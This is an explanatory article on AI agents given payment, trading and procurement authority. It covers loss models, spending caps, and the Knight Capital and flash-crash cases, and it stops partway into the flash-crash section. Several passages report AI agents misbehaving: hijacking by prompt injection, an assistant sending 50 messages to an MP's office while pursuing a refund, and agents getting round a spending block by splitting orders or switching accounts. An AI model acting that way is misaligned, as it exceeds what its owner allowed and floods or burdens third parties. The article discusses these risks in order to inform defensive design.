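# AI agents with payment, trading and procurement authority

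## What it means for an AI agent to have spending authority

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. It can search the web, fill in forms, send email and, if someone has set it up to do so, make payments. Spending authority is the technical and legal power to commit someone's money through a payment, a trade or a purchase order. Computer programs have had this power for decades. Trading firms let software send orders to stock exchanges, and subscriptions renew automatically. In 2026, general-purpose agents began to have spending authority on behalf of ordinary people as well as firms. These agents work from written instructions instead of the fixed rules older programs followed, so they can do tasks that nobody programmed, but they can also misunderstand the instructions.

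Automated buyers and traders have made mistakes that cost from about thirty dollars to hundreds of millions, with no attacker or bad intent involved. The size of the loss depended mostly on how much money each action could move, how fast the actions came, how soon someone stopped them, and how much of the money was recovered. How silly the mistake was made little difference.

### From text to payment

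A language model produces text and nothing else. To let it act, a developer writes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain description and some fields to fill in, and supplies that list to the model along with the user's request. When the model's output contains a block that names a tool and fills in its fields, an ordinary program around the model (the harness) picks out the block, checks its form and sends the matching request to a shop, bank or exchange. This is a tool call. The result comes back as more text, and the model carries on from there. An invented call for office supplies might look like this:

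```
issue_purchase_order(
  supplier: "Harbour Paper",
  item: "A4 copy paper",
  quantity: 40,
  unit: "pallet"
)
```

Suppose the office manager had asked for forty boxes, but the agent's order gave a different number. The harness would still place the order, because the supplier and item are known, the quantity is a whole number and the unit is permitted. It checks only the order's form, so it can catch a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but not a difference between the order and what the manager meant.

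The request also needs a credential, meaning the card token, account key or wallet key that a payment or trading system accepts as proof of authority. In the most familiar arrangement, the shop or browser already stores the card number, and the agent fills the basket and places the order as a person would. A card token is a number that stands in for the real card number. OpenAI uses tokens in ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service it launched on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that agents can pay without access to the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can pay through Link, a wallet run by the payment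 processor Stripe, which generates a new card number for each transaction.

Other credentials give an agent broader authority. A wallet key is the secret number that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and any program that can sign with it can move the funds without a bank checking the transfer. A brokerage connection lets an agent place orders in a customer's investment account. Inside a firm, an agent may have the right to issue purchase orders, which commit the firm to pay later. The delay gives someone a few hours or days to notice a mistaken order, but a supplier who has already accepted it may still hold the firm to it.

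Much of the engineering in the consumer products goes into keeping the credential away from the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (September 2026) states that Muse uses passwords and payment methods without seeing them, and that a separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Hiding a card number makes it hard to leak or steal, but gives no protection when an authorized agent orders the wrong thing.

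The law has lagged behind. The documentation for Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* notes that payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. With an agent, that click may never happen. Monica Eaton, founder of the dispute-handling firm Chargebacks911, told the British business site TechRound: "Intent is no longer captured at checkout but in the permissions granted beforehand." A permission is much vaguer than a basket with a total, and most problems with agents misreading a buyer's wishes start with that vagueness.

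### How widespread agent spending is

Meta's Muse agent went on sale to Americans on 8 September 2026. The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up and a quarter of them used it daily. He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, arrived later the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to the $20 tier and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). What a Dot can buy depends on the accounts its user connects.

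Ownership of AI agents is a poor guide to how much money they spend. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments and recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, or roughly one dollar in two thousand. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) takes both figures from the *New York Times*. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) counts orders instead of dollars and puts the agents' share at about one in 6,150.

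Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, put agent orders in the same week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, though from a low base. Forter's order sizes are more useful for judging losses. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. About 72% of agent orders were under $200, and 4% were over $1,000. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November, Elon Musk's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Four in five agent orders went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent filled in forms as a person would, and the rest went through checkouts built for agents.

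That last detail may explain why merchants are unsure how many agents they serve. TechRound reports that 58% of UK online merchants surveyed by The Payments Association, a British industry body, believed agents had already bought from them, though many shops have no proper means of telling. Shoppers are more cautious than the product launches suggest. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. Research for the payment company Worldpay, also reported in TechRound, found that people were most comfortable with agents making routine purchases under $100. Actual agent orders average twice that, probably because early users are bolder than the public and because the products still ask for approval. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that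 Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a card. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the buying over time, Steele writes.

All these figures cover only shop orders. They exclude trades, cryptocurrency transfers and purchase orders inside firms, any one of which can be very large.

### Misreading, deception and misuse

An agent with a valid credential can spend badly because it misread something, because an attacker deceived it, or because its owner misused it.

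An agent can make a wrong purchase through misreading, without anyone meaning harm. At a conference in June 2026, Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, gave the example of an agent that buys a blazer from the Gap that its owner never wanted. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same panel also worried about deception. Criminals may hijack a legitimate agent and shop with it, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or email so that the agent reads it and takes it for an instruction. In cases of misuse, the owner is the one acting dishonestly. An owner might use an agent to buy prohibited goods or to spend an employer's money on private purchases, or might approve an order and later tell the bank that the agent acted alone.

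Fraud and misreading need different defences. Fraud systems try to establish whether the buyer is who it claims to be and whether its instructions are genuine. An agent that misreads its owner's request passes both checks, because it is the right agent with a valid credential and the owner did ask for something. Better identity checks would therefore not have stopped the blazer order.

In practice, it can be hard to tell why an agent made a purchase. If it buys counterfeit shoes, it may have misjudged the listing, the seller may have written the listing to fool it, or the owner may have wanted cheap copies. The transaction record is identical in all three cases. A spending limit, such as a $100 cap, is useful because it applies whatever the reason for the purchase.

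### What an agent can misread

A user's instruction can leave it unclear whether an agent should buy something, or what it should buy. "Find me a flight to Lisbon" and "get me a flight to Lisbon" differ by one word, but only the second is a request to buy. "Order the usual" is ambiguous if the user's order history contains two possible matches. People often leave such details open because a human assistant would ask.

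Agents can also make mechanical errors with quantities and units. Shops sell by the item, the pack and the case. Many payment interfaces take amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 5000 means fifty dollars if the currency is dollars and five thousand yen if it is yen, which has no smaller coin. An agent that confuses these units still submits a valid number, so the payment goes through.

An agent can also be wrong about how much money is in the account, which goods are already on their way, or which bills have already been paid. In the classic case, a payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost in the network, so the agent pays again. Programmers guard against this by attaching a unique reference to each payment so that the payment service ignores repeats, but this fails if the agent treats the retry as a new order and generates a new reference. An agent can also get the price wrong,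 because the listed figure may be out of date, leave out delivery, or cover only the first month of a contract.

An agent with spending authority can misread whether its actions are real. Developers test payment software with dummy cards in a practice mode, which returns messages much like live ones. *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, describes an experiment that relied on this resemblance. Six assistants could read the live web, but every email they sent went to simulated recipients who wrote back. An agent that can mistake a simulation for the real world can also make the opposite mistake and spend real money while believing it is in a test.

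Approval screens help prevent some mistakes. A person who sees "40 pallets" and a five-figure total will probably stop, but they have little chance of spotting a duplicate payment, because it looks exactly like the correct one.

How often agents go wrong is hard to pin down, partly because failing a task is different from overspending. The best recent test of everyday errands is ShellBench, which its makers released on 24 November 2026. It gives agents 100 tasks, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, in workspaces that contain receipts, outdated records and sometimes planted instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks, and that 15.7% of all attempts across twelve models failed at least one safety check. An unfinished errand usually wastes only time, so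 Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) scores agents separately on trust, meaning they do only what the user agreed to, and on completion, meaning they don't give up on the job. Wajo's own assistant, Fo, scored 94% on trust and 71% on completion, though a company grading its own product deserves some suspicion. Even if 94% is right, an agent that runs several errands a day would overstep every week or so.

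### A simple model of the loss

Four factors settle most of what a misreading costs:

loss = value per action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped × share that cannot be recovered

Multiplying the first three factors gives gross spending, the money that left before anyone intervened, and the fourth factor converts gross spending into loss. The minutes run from the first wrong action to the last, so they include the time someone takes to notice, decide that something is wrong, and find a way to stop it.

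The fourth factor is reversibility, which varies widely by payment method. The AP2 documentation distinguishes "pull" payments such as cards, in which the merchant draws the money, from "push" payments such as instant bank transfers and digital currencies, in which the payer sends it. A card purchase can be undone if the shop accepts a return or the card issuer reverses the payment after a dispute (a chargeback). Whether an agent's honest error qualifies for a chargeback is contested. A push payment is usually final unless the recipient agrees to return it. Reversing a trade requires trading back at the current market price.

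Getting money back is also subject to caps and deadlines. *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse purchases through Link come with some insurance, and that Link's help page lists caps of £250 a claim on no-fee returns and £1,000 on its refund guarantee. The cap on returns would cover Forter's average agent order but not its average travel order, at $509. In the Vals AI experiment, the assistants sought a £350 train refund after the 28-day claim window had closed, when a single claim before then might have been enough. One of them, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament.

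Two invented agents show how the factors trade off. A small importer's agent pays suppliers from a cryptocurrency wallet. It takes a payment address from an outdated record and sends $200,000 to a wallet whose key nobody holds any more. There is one action, over within a minute, and nothing comes back:

$200,000 × 1 × 1 × 1 = $200,000

A café chain's agent restocks supplies in orders of $20. One evening the stock feed fails and shows zero for everything, and the agent takes the zeros as fact. It places three orders a minute for eight hours, until the manager arrives. The sellers accept returns, and postage and restocking fees eat a tenth of the price:

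$20 × 3 × 480 × 0.1 = $2,880

Gross spending that night was $28,800. The café's agent made 1,440 mistakes and the importer's made one, but the café lost only about a seventieth as much. Its agent would have to run unnoticed for about 23 days to match the importer's loss. A manager who checked after one hour would have cut the café's loss to $360, but a faster response would not have helped the importer, because the money was gone before anyone could respond.

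The model crudely treats the factors as independent, but they sometimes aren't, which matters for larger cases. If the café's agent had run for those 23 days, the earliest orders would have been nearing the end of a 28-day return window, and the unrecoverable share would soon have started rising from 10% towards 100%. In a financial market, buying quickly and in large amounts pushes up the price the buyer pays, so more actions per minute also mean a worse result on each one.

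### Kinds of limit

Owners and payment companies can cap what an agent spends in several ways, and each cap acts on a different part of the formula.

| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No payment above $100 | Value per action | Any number of payments of $99 |
| Per period | $500 a day | Value per action × actions per minute, averaged over the day | Another $500 tomorrow |
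| Cumulative | $2,000 in total | Gross spending, the first three factors together | The whole $2,000 in one payment |
| By merchant | Only listed shops or payees | The unrecoverable share, if everyone on the list takes returns | The wrong goods from the right shop |
| By expiry | Authority ends at 6 p.m. on Friday | Minutes until stopped | Everything spent before then |

A limit of $10,000 per transaction or a current list of approved payees would have prevented the importer's loss, but an expiry date would not. The results are reversed for the café, where no sensible cap per transaction would stop a $20 order. A cap of $500 a day would limit the night's gross spending to $500 and the loss to $50, or double those amounts if the allowance resets at midnight and the agent starts again. An authority that expired after an hour would have worked as well as the manager who checked after an hour,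 without anyone having to be awake.

Where a spending limit is enforced matters as much as its size. An owner can write "never spend more than $100" into the agent's instructions, but the model can misinterpret that instruction, lose track of it or trade it off against completing the task. A limit in the payment system, or in a separate program between the agent and the outside world, applies however the model interprets it. Meta's Sentinel is such a program, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise describes a separate check before Dots act, alongside rules that users write. The limit also has to use independent data, because if it counts spending from the same faulty feed that misled the agent, or in the same wrong unit, it will approve the mistake.

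Limits also rise over time. Osmonbekov reports that within a week of Muse's launch, Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits because people were buying more than either company had planned. Raising the limits was a reasonable response to demand, but it also increased the maximum loss. Every product whose customers complain about declined payments will face the same pressure to raise limits.

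## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: a router that kept sending orders

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm in Jersey City, New Jersey, that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems received 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market to fill them. The firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes and merged with a competitor within a year. The customers' orders were ordinary, and no attacker was involved.

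Most of what the public knows about the failure comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

The system at fault, SMARS, was an order router. It received a customer's whole order (the parent order) from other parts of Knight's platform and sent smaller orders (child orders) to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available there. For a customer who wanted 500 shares, it might send five child orders of 100 each.

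SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which included a counter. The counter added up the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight gave up Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. A simplified sketch, which is not Knight's actual code, shows why the move mattered:

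```
Before 2005                       After 2005

repeat:                           count the shares traded
  send a child order              repeat:
  count the shares traded           send a child order
  stop if the order is full         stop if the order is full
```

In the second version, the code counts filled shares only once, before it sends the first child order. The count stays at zero, so the code never treats the parent order as filled and the loop never ends. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

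The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote router code for it and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The same flag would now switch on the new code on a server with the new software, but Power Peg on a server with the old software.

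SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Some observers blamed the exchange for hurrying its members. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that the scheme won approval only a month before its launch, and that the exchange had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year. But the exchange had published the details the previous October, Knight had tested the system successfully, and its rivals appeared to have no similar trouble.

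### What the router did in 45 minutes

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass that information to SMARS.

The 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades per parent order and 1,500 per second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and now had to buy them.

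Those trades moved prices against Knight. In 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's executions made up over half of all trading. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012). The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) attributed the losses to Knight then having to sell the overpriced shares back into the market for less. The $440 million was an early estimate, and by October Knight put the figure at $461.1 million, Wagner wrote.

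Adding the two positions together gives $6.65 billion of unwanted exposure, and the loss came to about 7% of that. In the terms of the loss model from the previous section:

$1,660 per execution × 89,000 executions a minute × 45 minutes × 0.07 ≈ $465 million

The average execution was for about 100 shares and added about $1,660 to Knight's positions. A person checking the trades one at a time would have seen little wrong with most of them.

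### Why nobody stopped it

Knight's own systems produced a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and from 8:01 these set off automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either. (A trader at Citigroup did see warnings on screen ten years later, and overrode them.)

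Senior staff noticed after the open that large positions were building up. They were looking at PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. It did not show account limits, so viewers had to know a limit already to see that Knight had passed it. PMON issued no automatic alerts and could not block orders. It also ran late when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

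The positions accumulated in the 33 Account, an internal account where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could see the total growing but could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

Knight capped the price of each order at 9.5% from the best price in the market when the order reached SMARS. But the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 of these orders.

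Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. At one point they undid the latest change, a natural first response to a fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse because the incoming orders had changed too, and their reused flag now activated the old Power Peg code on those servers as well. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the fault first.

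### A $2 million limit that nothing enforced

Knight had given the 33 Account a limit of $2 million on its gross position, which counts shares held and shares owed together. Had the unwanted positions built up evenly, the account would have passed that limit almost at once:

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.46 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

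The positions probably built up unevenly, since only one server was faulty at first. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in 81 seconds.

The limit made no difference because Knight had not connected it to the systems that sent orders. A person monitoring a limit has to notice a breach, decide that it is real and act, while software enforcing a limit rejects the next order automatically. Even if an employee had stopped the router after one minute, Knight would have built up about $148 million of positions at the average rate and lost about $10 million. With a block at $2 million and the same 7% loss, it would have lost about $140,000, and probably less because such a small position would hardly have moved prices.

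Such a block has to use up-to-date figures. If it had taken them from PMON, it would have had the same delays, and at the average rate each second of delay meant another $2.5 million. It also has to count orders that have been sent but not yet filled, which Knight's position limits did not do.

Blocking the 33 Account could have interrupted legitimate business, because the account held positions from several sources. But even if each false alarm had cost Knight $1 million, it would have taken one every trading day for more than a year and a half to add up to $460 million.

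One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but the firm had not built a similar stop into its router.

### The market access rule

US regulators had foreseen an accident of this kind. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange. Until then, some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's name without checking the orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gave the example of a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would have entered $720 million of orders. Knight's positions grew at less than half that rate, but Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders.

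The rule requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks before an order reaches the market. Some firms had asked to measure their exposure by completed trades, which would have let more orders through. The SEC required them to count orders when sent, because exposure builds up quickly, but let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to trade. Firms also worried that a filter for duplicates would reject genuine orders, and the SEC left them some freedom in setting it. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself and cannot leave them to its customers.

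The rule's main requirements had applied to Knight since July 2011, and some other parts since that November. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The table lists the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) alongside the SEC's findings.

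| Part of the rule | What a broker must do | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Maintain a system of risk controls and a written description of it | No adequate safeguards for installing new code or leaving old code in place; no guidance for emergencies; an incomplete and partly wrong description |
| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds | No firm-wide threshold that could block orders |
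| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates | No adequate check between SMARS and the market |
| (e)(1) | Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that ignored the risk of a router malfunction |
| (e)(2) | Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight also broke short-selling rules by mislabelling its short sales and not arranging to borrow the shares. It paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC said this was its first case under the market access rule.

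*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a jrvarma.in blog post from the same week as the SEC's order, ranked the missing retest in 2005 as the biggest failure and the missed server as perhaps the least serious. The blogger pointed out that the two worst decisions, in 2003 and 2005, came before the rule existed. The blogger also rejected the SEC's demand for checks inside SMARS, arguing that code called only by other code does not normally repeat the caller's checks, just as a program does not ask for the customer's password at every step.

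The point about timing is fair, but the password comparison doesn't fit a router like SMARS, which created new orders. A check on the 212 orders it received could not catch a fault in the millions it sent. The SEC gave a control comparing the two as an example of what was missing, and that control would have exposed the problem within moments.

Thirteen years after the accident, some firms still lacked reasonable pre-trade limits, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers. Some firms had weak procedures for changing limits during the day, including for making sure that temporary increases expired. FINRA recommended hard blocks, which stop an order outright, for bond orders that would breach a threshold. Staff can override soft blocks, and FINRA recommended that they record their reasons for doing so and that a supervisor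 review them.

### Cancelled trades and the rescue

Knight hoped to undo the trades, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled them in only six of the 148 stocks where it found irregular trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. That weekend Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the trades, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said on CNBC, "This was an error, by any definition this was an error," according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012).

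The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* explains the rules behind the decision. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC had made cancelling a trade depend on how far it was from the price that triggered the stock's circuit breaker, an automatic pause in trading. For a stock priced at $25 or less, the trade had to be at least 10% away from that price. These rules help a firm that makes a few absurd trades more than one that makes millions of trades at slightly wrong prices. They also protect the people on the other side, who traded in good faith and may already have resold the shares.

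Knight's share price fell 32% on the day of the accident and 63% the next, the New York Times reported. The trading loss caused "a loss of customer and counterparty confidence" and a shortage of cash that threatened the firm's ability to operate (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Some brokers stopped sending Knight orders.

On 6 August six financial firms, led by the investment bank Jefferies, invested $400 million in Knight. They received preferred stock convertible into 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each, when Knight had only about 98 million shares outstanding, according to the Daily Herald's *Knight avoids collapse with $400 million lifeline*. The existing owners were left with little more than a quarter of the company. They did not get to vote on the deal, because Knight's board told the stock exchange that waiting for a vote would endanger the firm. One of the rescuers, the trading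 firm Getco, bid for the whole company in November. The two combined on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

### The $7.5 million warning

Less than ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident. Over a weekend in October 2011, it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks, which continuously offer to buy and sell shares, was still using that data to set its prices.

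The firm responded with three changes. It restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist for future rehearsals. The second change was a good one, and a similar stop in SMARS would have saved the company. But Knight applied it only to the system that had failed. In the SEC's view, Knight changed only what was needed to keep the same problem from happening again. The SEC found that Knight had not asked whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from any system and for any reason. Knight also had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

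Owners of AI agents can easily do the same. When an agent orders the wrong item, they add an instruction about that item instead of capping what the agent can spend.

### From a router to an AI agent

*The origins of an incident* (McCallum, 2023) presents Knight as a warning to every company that uses software, AI or robots in a highly connected environment. Only some of Knight's failure applies to a language model with spending authority, because SMARS was fixed code that followed its steps exactly, without judgment.

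A spending cap that exists only in an AI agent's instructions is roughly equivalent to the unenforced limit on Knight's 33 Account. Automated routers and AI agents can also both act on outdated information. SMARS kept trading on an order that another system had recorded as complete, and in February 2026 a language-model agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens while relying on outdated information about its wallet.

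The speed of Knight's failure is only partly relevant to AI agents. A language model usually needs seconds to choose each action, while Knight's router completed about 1,500 trades a second. An agent that made one $1,660 trade every ten seconds would take about three hours and twenty minutes to reach a total of $2 million, which gives a person time to step in. That advantage disappears if the agent places large orders, if many copies of it run at once, or if it starts a conventional trading program and leaves it running. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that devise and carry out trading strategies with varying levels of human oversight.

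Testing is less conclusive for an AI agent than for conventional software. Power Peg's fault was the same every time, so a single retest in 2005 could have revealed it, and deleting the code would have removed it. A language model can pass a test and then mishandle a slightly different request, and its developers can't fix that by deleting a line of code.

An AI agent that read "Power Peg disabled" 97 times might have asked someone about it, or noticed that it had traded nearly two million shares for one small order. It might also have found a plausible explanation and carried on. A limit that blocked SMARS would have stopped it, but an agent trying to finish its task may split the order or try another account. A limit on an agent therefore has to cover every account and card it can reach.

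Credit also matters, because it let Knight take on billions of dollars of positions before it had to pay for them. Federal regulations at the time allowed US stock trades to settle up to three business days later. An agent that can borrow from a broker or issue purchase orders can, as Knight did, commit its owner to more money than the owner has, whereas one that spends from a prepaid balance can lose only that balance.

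## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the risk of many agents reacting alike

Knight's faulty router mostly harmed Knight itself. Two years earlier, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a selling program that worked as its owner had set it up helped push down the whole US stock market. Within minutes, other people's programs made the fall much worse. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points, most of them in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down. No news explained the drop, which became known as the flash crash.

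The official account is a joint staff report by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. They published it on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

### A sale tied to volume

The crash started in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value is $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or roughly $55,000 at the time. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall in prices can sell E-minis instead of the shares. If the market drops, the fund's gain on the contracts offsets part of its loss on the shares.

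Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The joint report did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said that its managers thought Europe's debt crisis was increasingly likely to spread to the United States and wanted to reduce the funds' exposure quickly.

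The company could have hired a broker to find buyers, entered the orders by hand, or used a program that took price into account. It chose a program that kept selling at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

The reasoning behind such a rule is sensible. Heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to deal, so a seller who keeps to a small share of it should not overwhelm the buyers. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole order on 6 May took 20 minutes.

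### How the volume fed on itself

The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell all day. As a group they rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they could take only a small part of a 75,000-contract order before they had to sell. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total.

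High-frequency traders did much of that trading with one another because there were too few long-term buyers. In one 15-second period, approximately, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The joint report called this a "hot-potato" effect. Each trade added to volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Then:

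sales this minute = 9% × (10,000 + *m* × sales last minute)

The program starts with 9% of 10,000, or 900 contracts. Its later sales depend on *m*:

| Minute | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

If every contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, the program's sales settle at 989 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, they settle at 1,636. Once *m* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, each minute's sales create enough volume to make the program sell more in the next minute, and the rate climbs until the order runs out. If each contract changes hands fifteen times, the program sells about 21,700 contracts in five minutes, even though no new buyers want to keep any.

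The real market was more complicated, since traders also trade contracts with each other for reasons unrelated to one large seller. But *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), which used confidential records of every E-mini trade that day, found that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its earlier level.

The program in effect treated volume as a sign of demand, even though much of the volume came from traders reselling contracts they had just bought. Either of two ordinary limits would have helped. A cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over at least 75 minutes regardless of volume, and a minimum price would have paused it when the market fell sharply.

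### The fall and the five-second pause

Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, about 35,000 of which came from the program. Long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Some of the difference went to arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and simultaneously sold the matching shares, or funds that track the index. This spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

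The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. and another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds. By then the waiting buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, activates when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points either way for the E-mini. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning, that matches buyers and sellers at one price.

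Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The E-mini, which had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, gained 6.4% in the next 23. The selling program kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51. More than half the order therefore went through in a rising market, and the same rule did far less harm once buyers had returned.

The five-second pause was too short for a person to do much, and not everyone accepts that it caused the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have left because they no longer trusted the data on their screens, then returned when the labels explained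 the discrepancy. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the joint report did not consider data delays the main cause.

### Shares for a penny

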